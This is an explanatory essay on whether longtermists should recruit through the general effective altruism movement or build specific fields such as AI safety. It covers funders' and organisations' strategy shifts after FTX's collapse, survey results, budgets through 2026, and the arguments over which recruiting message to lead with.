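# Building a general longtermist movement or building specific fields such as AI safety

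## What the two strategies are

People who want to protect the long-term future have two broad strategies for recruiting the many people the work needs. One is to build a general movement, a community with shared principles about doing good whose members then choose a problem to work on. The other is to build a specific field by recruiting people directly to work on one problem, such as the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) or the prevention of pandemics. In practice, the general movement has been effective altruism, including its longtermist wing. Until 2022 it was the main source of recruits for work on risks to humanity's survival. Since then, funders and organisers have moved some of their effort towards specific fields, mainly AI safety, and they disagree about how far this shift should go.

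### The ideas and how they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. The name dates from 2012. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from Giving What We Can, which encourages donations, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA runs the movement's conferences and supports hundreds of local groups.

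*Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, defines effective altruism by four principles. The first is scope sensitivity, the idea that some actions do far more good than others and that the size of the difference should guide choices. The others are impartiality between people near and far, a "scout mindset" of wanting to see what is true, and a readiness to face tradeoffs. The definition doesn't include any particular project. Effective altruists have worked on malaria, pandemics, factory farming and AI, and they call each of these broad problems a cause. Someone who is cause-neutral has no prior commitment to any cause and picks one by asking where they can do the most good.

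Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. By the far future they mean everything after some distant date, say a century from now. They apply this claim to the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate chooses. They argue that in these decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. In one of their examples, a graduate can train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and they think the expected benefits favour AI safety.

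Much of the work that longtermists favour aims to reduce existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), uses the term for risks of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. "Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term that covers global disasters whether or not humanity could recover.

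A cause-specific field consists of the researchers, organisations, training and funding devoted to one problem. The people in it need not share the same ethical views. AI safety, for example, includes technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, and policy work on how companies and governments develop them. Field-building means enlarging or improving such a field through courses, fellowships, events and grants.

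A person can hold some of these views without holding all of them. An engineer who expects a dangerous AI system within her lifetime has reason to work on AI safety, whatever she thinks about people in the far future. In the discussion under Tom Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), one commenter reported that many AI safety people within EA do not accept cause neutrality and just want to avert a near-term threat. Many effective altruists work on other causes. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* rated global poverty highest among causes, though those who said they were more engaged in EA gave more support to longtermist causes.

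The fields also differ in how much they depend on the movement. Global health and animal welfare existed before EA and would continue without it, so a doctor who tired of the movement could still work in global health. Another commenter under Barnes's post compared the roughly $400 million EA spent on global health and development in 2021 with nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health worldwide, which puts EA's share well under one per cent. AI safety grew up largely inside EA, and for years its researchers had few other places to go. This is one reason the argument about separate fields has mostly been about AI.

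### From broad to narrow

There are intermediate options between building a movement and building a field. An organiser can invite people into EA as a whole, into longtermism, into work on reducing existential risk, or into a single field.

| Starting point | What a newcomer has to accept | Work they may end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| EA as a whole | Some ways of helping do far more good than others, and evidence and reasoning can find them | Any cause, including global health and animal welfare, or building the movement itself |
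| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Reducing existential risk, research on priorities, other ways of improving the far future |
| Existential risk | Some dangers threaten humanity's whole future, and people can reduce them | AI safety, biosecurity, work on nuclear war |
| A single field | One particular danger is serious and needs more people | Research, policy or operations in that field |

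Arden Koehler, who worked at 80,000 Hours, distinguished the two ends of the spectrum in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023). Community-building for "EA per se" centres on the basic principles and treats every investment in a cause as tentative, lasting only while people remain convinced that it does the most good. A field doesn't require its members to keep reconsidering their cause, so biosecurity specialists can ask which biosecurity project is best without asking whether they should leave biosecurity.

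Before 2022, people often reached a narrow field through the broader levels. A newcomer might learn about effective altruism first, then longtermism, then existential risk, and only then biosecurity. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* (2022) argues against this sequence because people may drop out at any step, and organisers could connect them directly to the field. If half the audience accepted each of the three steps after the first, one person in eight would reach biosecurity. The loss looks smaller to someone who cares about the general movement, since a person who stops at effective altruism may still spend a career working on malaria.

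### One student, two groups

Suppose that Nadia, a second-year student of computer science, finds both kinds of group at her university.

In the general group, a newcomer takes an introductory course. EA's free online version lasts eight weeks and is taken in a small cohort. She reads that some charities help a hundred times as many people as others for the same money, and discusses whether distance should matter when she decides whom to help. She then learns about causes she could work on. UChicago EA, a student group, gives five examples: global health, AI safety, biosecurity, climate change and animal welfare. The organisers may suggest a conference or careers advice from 80,000 Hours, but she chooses the cause herself. Two years later she might be working for an animal charity, donating part of a programmer's salary or running the group. If she chooses AI safety, she still has to learn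 the subject.

The AI safety group starts by teaching AI safety itself. Nadia learns how engineers train AI systems, how a system might come to pursue something its designers did not intend, and how researchers have tried to prevent this. She may take a course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, which came out of the EA group in Cambridge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Her main decision is between technical research and policy. The group may never discuss whether she should work on AI rather than factory farming.

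The two strategies also require different knowledge from organisers. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who has run student groups of both kinds, argued in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that building a field rewards a strong grasp of its content. This screens organisers for that knowledge and prepares them to move into direct work later, which appeals to students who do not want to spend years on recruitment. He also expected that when effective altruists do much of the field-building and write much of the reading, students who join an AI safety group will meet them there too, and may come to share their ideas.

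### Why longtermists paid for people

People worried about extinction spent money on student groups for a reason that the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) explained in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His argument was about timing. Research on a distant danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone who works for a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that it addressed the wrong risk, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. So, other things equal, an hour of specific research is worth more later, when people understand the threat better.

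Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord listed changing course, acquiring skills and increasing the number of people who will work on the problem. Recruits find further recruits, so a movement can grow exponentially until it has reached the people most open to its ideas. He thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of labour later, whereas specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. He also preferred general-purpose resources, such as money, influence and committed people, because they can go towards whatever turns out to matter.

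These were order-of-magnitude guesses, and Ord gave caveats. Fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and some early research was necessary to show that a risk was credible and to attract academics. The argument also depended on having enough time, because early recruitment produces fewer hours of later work when less time remains. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers, and inferred that 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk arrived.

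Greaves and MacAskill argued that even if no direct attempt to help the far future looked good now, a society could fund research into which attempts would work, or save its money until a good one appeared. A group of capable people with no fixed cause is a reserve much like those savings.

EA was well placed to supply such people because it already had university groups, conferences and a careers service, while the fields had little of their own. As late as June 2022, *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* listed no organisation devoted to donations, careers or coordination in biosecurity, only informal networks and a new hub in Boston. For coordination in AI alignment, it listed only some small conferences.

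The best evidence that the movement did recruit for existential risk is a survey by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2020 it asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, what had most increased the good they expected to do. Eli Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that 80,000 Hours, CEA and local and university EA groups ranked near the top on several measures, alongside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the writings of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Among the groups, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the total effect.

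The foundation mostly invited people whom its staff and advisers already knew and thought promising. Rose called the results primarily data about success stories, with very little on people who turned away. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018. The answers show that many people whom longtermist funders valued had come through EA, but not how many would have come through an AI safety group, since hardly anyone had had the chance.

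### The strategy in March 2022

Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) describes the earlier approach most clearly. Zabel led the four-person team, which drew on the foundation's longtermist budget. It aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people with the motivation and skills to work on longtermist projects, rather than to reduce any risk directly. In her experience, most such projects lacked suitable people who shared their aims, and money was easier to find.

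The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had passed $65 million for 2022 by the time Zabel wrote. She warned against measuring success by these sums, because she believed the best tenth of the grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

Because committed people were scarcer than money, the team had begun trying to save those people's time, even when this meant spending more money. Careers advising takes the time of someone who could be doing other longtermist work, while a scholarship takes mostly money. Zabel thought that grants like scholarships usually achieved less per dollar but could achieve more per hour of skilled labour, so the team set up open programmes for undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding and new university courses. It also spent less time checking whether familiar grantees deserved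 their grants. She trusted these grantees partly because of the team's own research, in which people whose work the team's advisers thought promising said that the funded projects had helped them. This is reasonable evidence that the projects reached such people, but weaker evidence about what they would have done otherwise.

The plans for the next few years were broad: outreach to high-school students and undergraduates, books and videos about EA and longtermism, training in careful reasoning, and groups outside the English-speaking West. But the first item on the list of projects that might use tens of millions of dollars more was bringing people into AI safety research specifically, through courses and university groups. Field-building was thus already part of the strategy eight months before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of EA's largest donors. Open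 Philanthropy later dropped both "longtermist" and "effective altruism" from the team's name, changing it to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

### The next dollar and the next organiser

Few people in this debate want to end either kind of work. Koehler favoured a modest shift of resources towards specific fields, with substantial support for EA itself. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that in 2023 a working group of senior staff from Open Philanthropy, CEA and 80,000 Hours, together with MacAskill, came close to consensus that funders should keep paying EA group organisers and also fund promising AI safety groups generously.

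A larger poll found similar views. Before a private meeting in 2023, 41 of 45 invited leaders answered the survey reported in *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA*. On a scale from 1 to 7, they agreed only mildly (4.7 on average) that "we" should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA. They agreed more firmly (5.4) that the top 20 universities should have separate student groups for EA and for AI safety. Several said their answers applied "on the current margin", and several objected that the questions set up false dichotomies. Most of these leaders worked for organisations that build EA or for the foundation that funds them, so the group was unlikely to include anyone who thought the movement should close. Still, they controlled much of the money and many of the programmes, and they disagreed about how much of these to devote to each strategy.

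Proportion matters because the resources are scarce. A capable student can run one group well, and probably not two. So where should the next dollar or organiser go? The answer depends on five questions:

1. Which message brings in people who will do useful work, and do they need to accept longtermism first?
2. Which path turns more newcomers into workers, and at what cost?
3. When a scandal hits one part of the movement, how far does the damage spread to the others?
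4. Can people and money move if the evidence changes, or if there is less time than Ord assumed?
5. What happens to standards of reasoning, and to shared values, when people join for a cause and not for a set of principles?

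## How funders and organisations changed course after 2022

### A small number of funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, comes close to deciding how much money goes to the general movement and how much to particular fields, though no single body controls the split. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the foundation's giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, spread over global health, animal welfare, AI safety and EA itself.

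The foundation has the most influence over organisations with no other large donor. Zach Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in 2024, wrote that most of CEA's money came from the foundation's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which Zabel had led under its earlier name. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To win its next grant, CEA also had to show progress on the measures its funder cared about. A team concerned with emerging technology could therefore limit which causes a cause-neutral organisation served without giving it any instructions.

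Leaders of other organisations described something similar in August 2023. In an anonymous questionnaire, 23 of them rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy and to CEA on its priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for CEA. These averages are rough, because only about half of those invited answered and the invitees included several Open Philanthropy staff, but the gap between them is wide.

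The foundation's internal structure may matter as much as its preferences. It had long split its community funding between longtermist and global health and wellbeing programmes. An organiser in New York suspected that this split had shaped EA community-building more than any other structural decision.

### November 2022

For a short time, a second large funder seemed likely to reduce this dependence. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made longtermist grants until it collapsed along with the exchange in November 2022. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

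Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, estimated that longtermist work had several hundred million dollars a year less than people had expected a year earlier. The estimate doesn't measure cuts to existing budgets, and they took many of their numbers from public posts without checking them. They also found that by September 2023 two funds that make smaller grants, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, expected to fall short by about $450,000 and $550,000 a month respectively. FTX was only part of the reason, as Open Philanthropy had also decided to stop funding them directly and instead match other people's donations for a while.

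CEA's spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff grew only from 24 to 34. Robinson and CEA's chief of staff later recalled that people in the FTX years believed money was practically infinite, which had discouraged organisations from learning to raise it. In 2024 CEA cut its spending by 24 per cent, mostly by spending less on events, and deliberately put off trying to enlarge the community.

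OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX failed, and politicians and the public began to pay much more attention to AI. In October 2023 Skoglund and Jona cited a forthcoming AI law in the European Union, a forum in the US Senate and a global summit in Britain. Five grantmakers had started that year, four of them focused on AI or longtermism. Two of these, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received roughly 600 and 500 applications for fairly small sums.

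AI safety thus had more applicants and more potential donors when the general movement lost its second major funder. But the field could not absorb money immediately. Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff, and in September 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety.

### The working group of 2023

Alexander Berger, who now runs the foundation, convened the working group in March 2023 to discuss whether EA should recruit more for particular causes. He invited Zabel and James Snowden from Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. Another Open Philanthropy employee staffed the group. Half of the group's eight members, including Berger, worked for Open Philanthropy.

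The members exchanged memos, gathered a little evidence on how FTX had changed people's view of EA, and met twice. They stopped there partly because they struggled to find disagreements that would change what anyone did. They then answered an anonymous survey about ideas raised in the meetings.

The main question was how far EA should shift its recruitment from outreach presented as EA to projects about particular causes. On a scale from 0 (all EA outreach) to 10 (all cause-specific projects), with 5 meaning no change, most respondents favoured a moderate shift towards causes, answering between 6 and 8, and one chose 3. Several worried about overshooting and cutting outreach that had a strong record.

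Their other answers show where they drew the line:

| Proposal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Replace at least one EA Global, CEA's main conference, with one on existential risk or AI risk | All agreed |
| Stop running EA Global in its current form | All disagreed |
| Avoid the term "effective altruism" | All disagreed |
| Avoid big media campaigns about EA for now | Seven agreed, one disagreed |
| Run only conferences about specific causes or questions | Three agreed, five disagreed |
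| Rename the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site | Three agreed, five disagreed |
| Have 80,000 Hours be more explicit about its focus on existential risk | Five agreed, two disagreed, one was neutral |
| Create a separate Open Philanthropy programme for EA as a set of principles | Five agreed, two disagreed |

Members agreed mainly on trying a new conference, and differed more over whether it would work as a permanent change. They also rated the damage to EA's reputation as meaningful but not catastrophic, which may explain why none of them wanted to abandon the name.

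Six of the eight thought that a significant share of EA outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. This is a reason to build separate fields even if doing so is no more efficient. If the people running Nadia's introductory course mainly hope that she will work on AI, it is more candid to invite her to an AI safety group.

The New York organiser objected that nobody in the group ran a local community. Her view of cause-specific work had changed after she helped hundreds of newcomers in person. She feared that funders would dismantle organisations that had taken years to build, and she argued that an established regional EA group would be better at building a field in its own city than a new organisation with no contacts. If she was right, funders could pay for more field-building without moving money to new groups.

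The working group had no decision-making power, but CEA later held one EA Global on global catastrophic risks in the San Francisco Bay Area. Zabel's team expected to spend a larger share of its money on longtermist fields and a smaller share on EA, while still giving EA meaningful funding.

### A wider survey that August

The leaders polled before that year's Meta Coordination Forum, a private meeting, held similar views. On average, they mildly preferred building particular fields to building EA, with a mean rating of 4.72 where 4 was neutral. The standard deviation was 1.38, so many were probably neutral or preferred building EA.

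Respondents had firmer views on how AI safety and EA should relate. They wanted EA to keep sending people into AI safety, but they did not want the field to depend on EA. On average, they agreed that most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas (5.4), that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA (5.7), and that most EA outreach should discuss AI safety (5.6). They mostly opposed turning every EA Global into a conference about a specific cause (3.1).

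On average, respondents thought the community should devote 47 per cent of its resources over the next five years to reducing existential risk from AI, about 19 per cent to other existential risks, 14 per cent to people alive in the near term and 12 per cent to animals. In a separate question about how to divide the same resources by type of work, they gave 68 per cent to direct work, 23 per cent to building communities and fields, and 8 per cent to research comparing causes. Several respondents could not tell which category some work belonged to, since campaigning for AI policy, for example, can also recruit people.

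Three of them feared that EA was shifting too far towards AI, three that it was changing too much in reaction to setbacks such as FTX, and three that it relied too heavily on Open Philanthropy.

Robinson warned that treating such surveys as guidance could make them self-reinforcing. If leaders who favour work on existential risk use their own answers to justify more of it, the organisers may invite more people who do that work the next time, and the survey will then support it even more strongly. The results are good evidence of what the people in charge intended in 2023, but poor evidence that the intention was right.

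### The funding team's new name and budget

Zabel's team had formally been called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). After the renaming, Open Philanthropy said the team aimed to increase the number of people trying to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. A recruit could fit that description without having heard of longtermism. The foundation also renamed the wider portfolio from "longtermist" to "global catastrophic risks".

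In November 2025 the foundation itself became Coefficient Giving. It wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, the vehicle for Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, and to attract other donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

The team says it gave away more than $150 million in 2025, at least two and a half times what it had committed in 2021. By then it worked mostly on AI, and its 11 staff made up a third of the foundation's grantmaking capacity in that field. Its large grantees included MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. It also still funded CEA, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Because the budget had grown so much, the general movement could receive a smaller share and still get more money than before.

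In 2021 the foundation had one call for applications from outreach projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism*, it later replaced this with two, one for work that prepares people to deal with AI and another for catastrophic risks, EA and other topics. Money for strengthening the EA movement now comes from a fund that Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes as a complement to the separate funds for AI and biosecurity.

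General recruitment also gets a smaller amount of money from the global health side of the foundation. Its fund for effective giving and careers began in 2022 and had made over 60 grants worth more than $30 million by March 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). That is about a fifth of what the capacity-building team spent in 2025. The fund supports charities that raise donations for global health, and programmes that help people move into useful careers in general. The foundation planned to nearly triple the money available.

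### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

The careers service 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also published research and interviews on many others. In 2025 it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate its new work on AGI. It argued that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that people who entered the field soon could still influence laws and norms that governments and companies had not yet settled, and that it had an audience it could direct to the field.

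80,000 Hours presented this as a cause-neutral decision, writing that it still held EA's values and that those values now led it to focus on AI. The change is therefore ambiguous evidence in the debate between the two strategies. A general organisation reconsidered its priorities and changed focus, much as Ord had hoped a flexible movement would, but this left newcomers with one fewer general organisation.

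The service kept its old articles online but stopped planning new ones on topics unrelated to AGI. Its job board would still list other roles, but with a higher bar for including them. It would do less EA community-building and little or no research into careers outside AI. It judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, so some work on pandemics and nuclear weapons still qualified.

The main objection came from a commenter who supported the AGI work but wanted it done under a new name. The commenter argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building readers' trust and its search rankings, and that small new organisations could not soon replace it as a way into many causes. The commenter added that losing this route might hurt even someone who cared only about AI, because if powerful AI was five years away, the world would need specialists in nuclear weapons and biosecurity,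 including ones who did not believe the forecast.

Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that a second website remained possible, but that the difficult decision was what to do with the staff and website they already had. They felt the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that a narrower service might lose some of its usual audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI. They called the decision a bet and hoped to reach other people in exchange.

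After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its forecast from "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade", because its staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept its strategy. A later date leaves more time for building a general longtermist movement, the slower approach it had given up, but still much less than the decades Ord assumed.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays general

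CEA faced a similar choice and decided not to specialise in AI. While it looked for a new chief executive, its board was open to other strategies. Robinson later listed several that CEA had turned down, including shutting down, splitting up or becoming an AI organisation. In August 2024 he committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting EA's principles above any one cause.

He gave three main reasons. Thousands of people had changed their careers or donations because they were asking how to do more good, and advertising for a single cause might never have reached them. A community that shares principles can also change its priorities when it learns something new. Finally, people from different causes learn from one another when they meet. AI safety advocates, for instance, had asked animal welfare campaigners how to press companies to make voluntary commitments.

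Robinson accepted several arguments against his policy. He agreed that EA could be an echo chamber, that a scandal in one cause could hurt people in another, and that concentrating on a single cause builds expertise and useful contacts. He argued that some organisations should take each approach and that CEA was well suited to the general one, but he did not claim that the general approach was much better. His position is easier to defend than a claim about where most of the money should go, and it is compatible with 80,000 Hours' decision. However, the general approach depends more on CEA now that 80,000 Hours has left it.

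A principles-first policy still involves choosing between causes. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, a third of main-stage content was about issues that cut across causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent was about existential risk, 21 per cent about global health and development, and 15 per cent about animal welfare. Existential risk took up about 43 per cent of all main-stage content. CEA's introductory course spent three weeks on ideas illustrated by global health and animals, and three on longtermism, AI and the claim that this century may be the most important in history. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention of any cause, though he sometimes worried that this went too far. He attributed the balance to the opinions of CEA's staff, its funders and people who had thought a lot about priorities.

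For 2025 and 2026, CEA set out to make the community grow again, in what Robinson and the chief of staff (2026) called the first concerted effort since FTX collapsed. CEA also wanted to improve EA's reputation and find more donors, because depending on one foundation endangered the whole movement. Robinson and the chief of staff reported that participation in CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. CEA spent $21.8 million that year. Excluding programmes it had newly taken over, its spending was almost the same as in 2024, while its staff grew from 42 to 66.

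The goal for 2026 is lower, at 10 to 15 per cent. CEA wants to spend the year preparing for much faster growth from 2027. Parts of the plan have gone slowly. CEA had hoped to employ seven people full-time on communications by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because the damage to EA's reputation made candidates nervous about the job.

### What FTX caused

Members of the working group said that the collapse of FTX, rapid progress in AI, and wider acceptance that AI could be dangerous had prompted their discussion. All three came within a few months, so comparing the years before and after 2022 cannot separate their effects, though the order of events and the reasons people gave help a little.

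FTX's collapse clearly caused the loss of expected funding, and it contributed to CEA's cuts and to the advice against publicity. It also changed how leaders worked. Invitees to the 2023 forum rated the change in their own actions at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the lessons they described were mostly about better governance, crisis planning, and more careful vetting of donors and leaders. Recruiting for particular causes was not a common answer.

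Claire Zabel's plans from March 2022 show that the turn towards AI safety had begun before FTX failed. Her team's later shift from EA to specific fields had also begun before the working group finished, but this is weaker evidence because FTX had already collapsed by then.

Later decisions are harder to attribute to FTX. 80,000 Hours gave the prospect of AGI as its only reason for changing course in 2025. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In the foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explained that more capable models had made safety experiments more practical, so the main limits were now money and people. He had spent most of his career there on global health and other work on present-day wellbeing, and had doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues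 thought. By March 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default, and admitted that people who expected AGI soon had predicted the recent past better than he had.

The capacity-building team's focus also suggests that reputation was not the main reason for the change. Some distance from EA's damaged name would have helped biosecurity as much as AI safety. If reputation had been the main reason, the team should have expanded its work in both fields, but it came to work mostly on AI.

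Progress in AI would therefore probably have moved money and recruitment towards AI safety even if FTX had survived. That shift might not have taken much away from the general movement, since there would have been more longtermist money for both. FTX's collapse better explains why EA stopped trying to grow for two years and why some organisers wanted AI safety to have its own name. Either AI progress or the collapse could explain why the funding team was renamed.

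### Budgets in 2026

The latest figures suggest that the change in EA funding is more complicated than a move from everything else to AI. Most of the figures below come from Coefficient Giving's letter and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell recommends charities, mainly in global health, that save or improve lives cheaply.

| Spending | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
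|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants | $46 million (2024) | $157 million (2025) |
| Its capacity-building team, mostly on AI | $60 million (2021) | Over $150 million (2025) |
| GiveWell's grants | $418 million (2025) | Likely to approach or exceed $1 billion (2026) |
| CEA's running costs | $25.1 million (2023) | $21.8 million (2025) |

The rows overlap, because the capacity-building team funds much of CEA's budget and Coefficient Giving supplies much of GiveWell's money. The table also leaves out other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks and directed over $50 million in 2025.

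Funding for global health has reversed most sharply. Skoglund and Jona noted that in 2023 GiveWell expected its money from Open Philanthropy to fall from about $251 million that year to $71 million in 2025, and the foundation seemed likely to give a growing share to catastrophic risks. In July 2026 the foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving, instead raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge, but it expected much more philanthropy of this kind in future and wanted charities to be large enough to use the money. By contrast, Berger warned in March that AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time helping create new organisations that could use more money later.

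The money for finding and training people is still concentrated on AI, and a grant for mosquito nets saves lives without bringing anyone into EA. But recruiting people specifically for AI has proved compatible with generous funding for global health, at least while total funding keeps growing.

### Donors from the AI companies

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving expects would come from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the offering price. One per cent of that would be about as much as Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. The company also plans a Public Benefit Fund with 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. Olson (2026) pointed out in *How AI giants will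 reshape global philanthropy* that some of the founders and employees have close ties to EA. About half the staff take part in a donation-matching scheme.

It is very uncertain how much of this money will reach either strategy. The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then. Anthropic has suggested that its fund could help workers whose jobs AI affects, and its own safety research will continue inside the company, but neither pays for student groups.

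Even a small part of the money could change who sets the balance between building a general movement and building specific fields. Berger has said he does not expect his foundation to be overwhelmingly dominant among the new donors. Its structure may still favour specific fields, because donors who give over $250,000 a year can join a fund for AI safety or animal welfare without deciding whether EA deserves support.

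CEA hopes to attract some of these donors too. It merged with EA Funds in July 2025 to broaden the movement's sources of money. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. In early 2026 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement itself, was still in maintenance mode while CEA looked for someone to run it full-time.

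## Which message brings people in, and whether it needs longtermism

In the general group at Nadia's university, newcomers first hear about charities and distant strangers, and later about AI. In July 2022 Zabel wrote a memo arguing that recruiters who mainly want to reduce existential risk should use this route less and start with the risk more often. By the time she published it in June 2023, she held most of its conclusions more strongly. She called the argument her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position.

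### The case for starting with the danger

Zabel's main premise was that people can decide to work on existential risk without accepting EA or longtermism. If a dangerous technology may arrive soon, it threatens them, their families and everything they have worked for, and common morality already treats preventing such harm as noble.

People have to accept more to be drawn in by the older messages. For EA, they have to use numbers to compare ways of helping and be willing to take up problems that may not move them. Longtermism also involves caring about people in the distant future for abstract reasons. Zabel worried that some capable people would agree with all this but then do something they found more exciting. She also thought the word "longtermism" was misleading for anyone who fears a disaster within years, because it suggests sustainability and remote concerns.

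Zabel imagined that the people who work on existential risk woke up with no memory of how they came to it, and then learned how large and near the risks might be. She thought they would find it needlessly complicated to invent EA as a way to recruit others. Recruiting through EA had made more sense ten years earlier, when the risks seemed remote and a person needed some concern for the far future to put them first. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had explained why it might be dangerous, and respected institutions had handled COVID-19 worse than many expected. She also compared existential risk work with global health and farm animal welfare, where people with no interest in EA produce much of the value.

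She proposed a milder change than the argument might suggest: more courses, books, events and conversations that begin with existential risk, and a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years. She did not want to stop bringing people in through EA or retire the words "EA" and "longtermism". She favoured some recruiting straight into single fields, but thought a broader label still helped to introduce ideas such as the difference between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe.

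Zabel gave several counterarguments herself. The one she took most seriously was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk whom the existential-risk message alone had drawn in, though this seemed less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through EA. EA also has likeable ideas and success stories from fighting poverty, which make work on preventing extinction seem less strange. Some of her colleagues specifically wanted people with broad altruistic values working on powerful technologies. The shortage of people recruited by the existential-risk message alone is only weak evidence against her case, because recruiters had seldom tried that approach.

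Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, made a similar argument earlier in 2022 in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. He reduced the pitch to two claims: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thought either claim was enough to justify a career. Both already sound strange to most listeners, he argued, and each further claim about moral philosophy risks losing more of them. Nanda did the work without relying on longtermist philosophy himself. He gave people alive today more weight than distant future people and did not really identify as a longtermist.

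The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. On those dates, a listener under about fifty could be among the victims, so he saw little need to begin the argument with people in the year 30,000. Starting with the risk would also focus the argument on whether the danger is really that high, the question that most needs an answer. Alexander thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagreed in practice, except about projects that add slightly to economic growth for centuries and attempts to shift a civilisation's values.

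Neither proposal offers much to effective altruists who work on poverty or animals. A commenter on the forum copy of *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* complained that presenting its pitch as the new one for EA left these people out. Nanda called this fair, but answered that most people who wrote introductory material were longtermists anyway.

### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill, who was then promoting a book on longtermism, agreed in a reply under Alexander's post that existential risk deserved more attention. He still preferred to promote longtermism, though not strong longtermism. He thought the weaker claim had almost all the practical value of the stronger one and was much more likely to be true.

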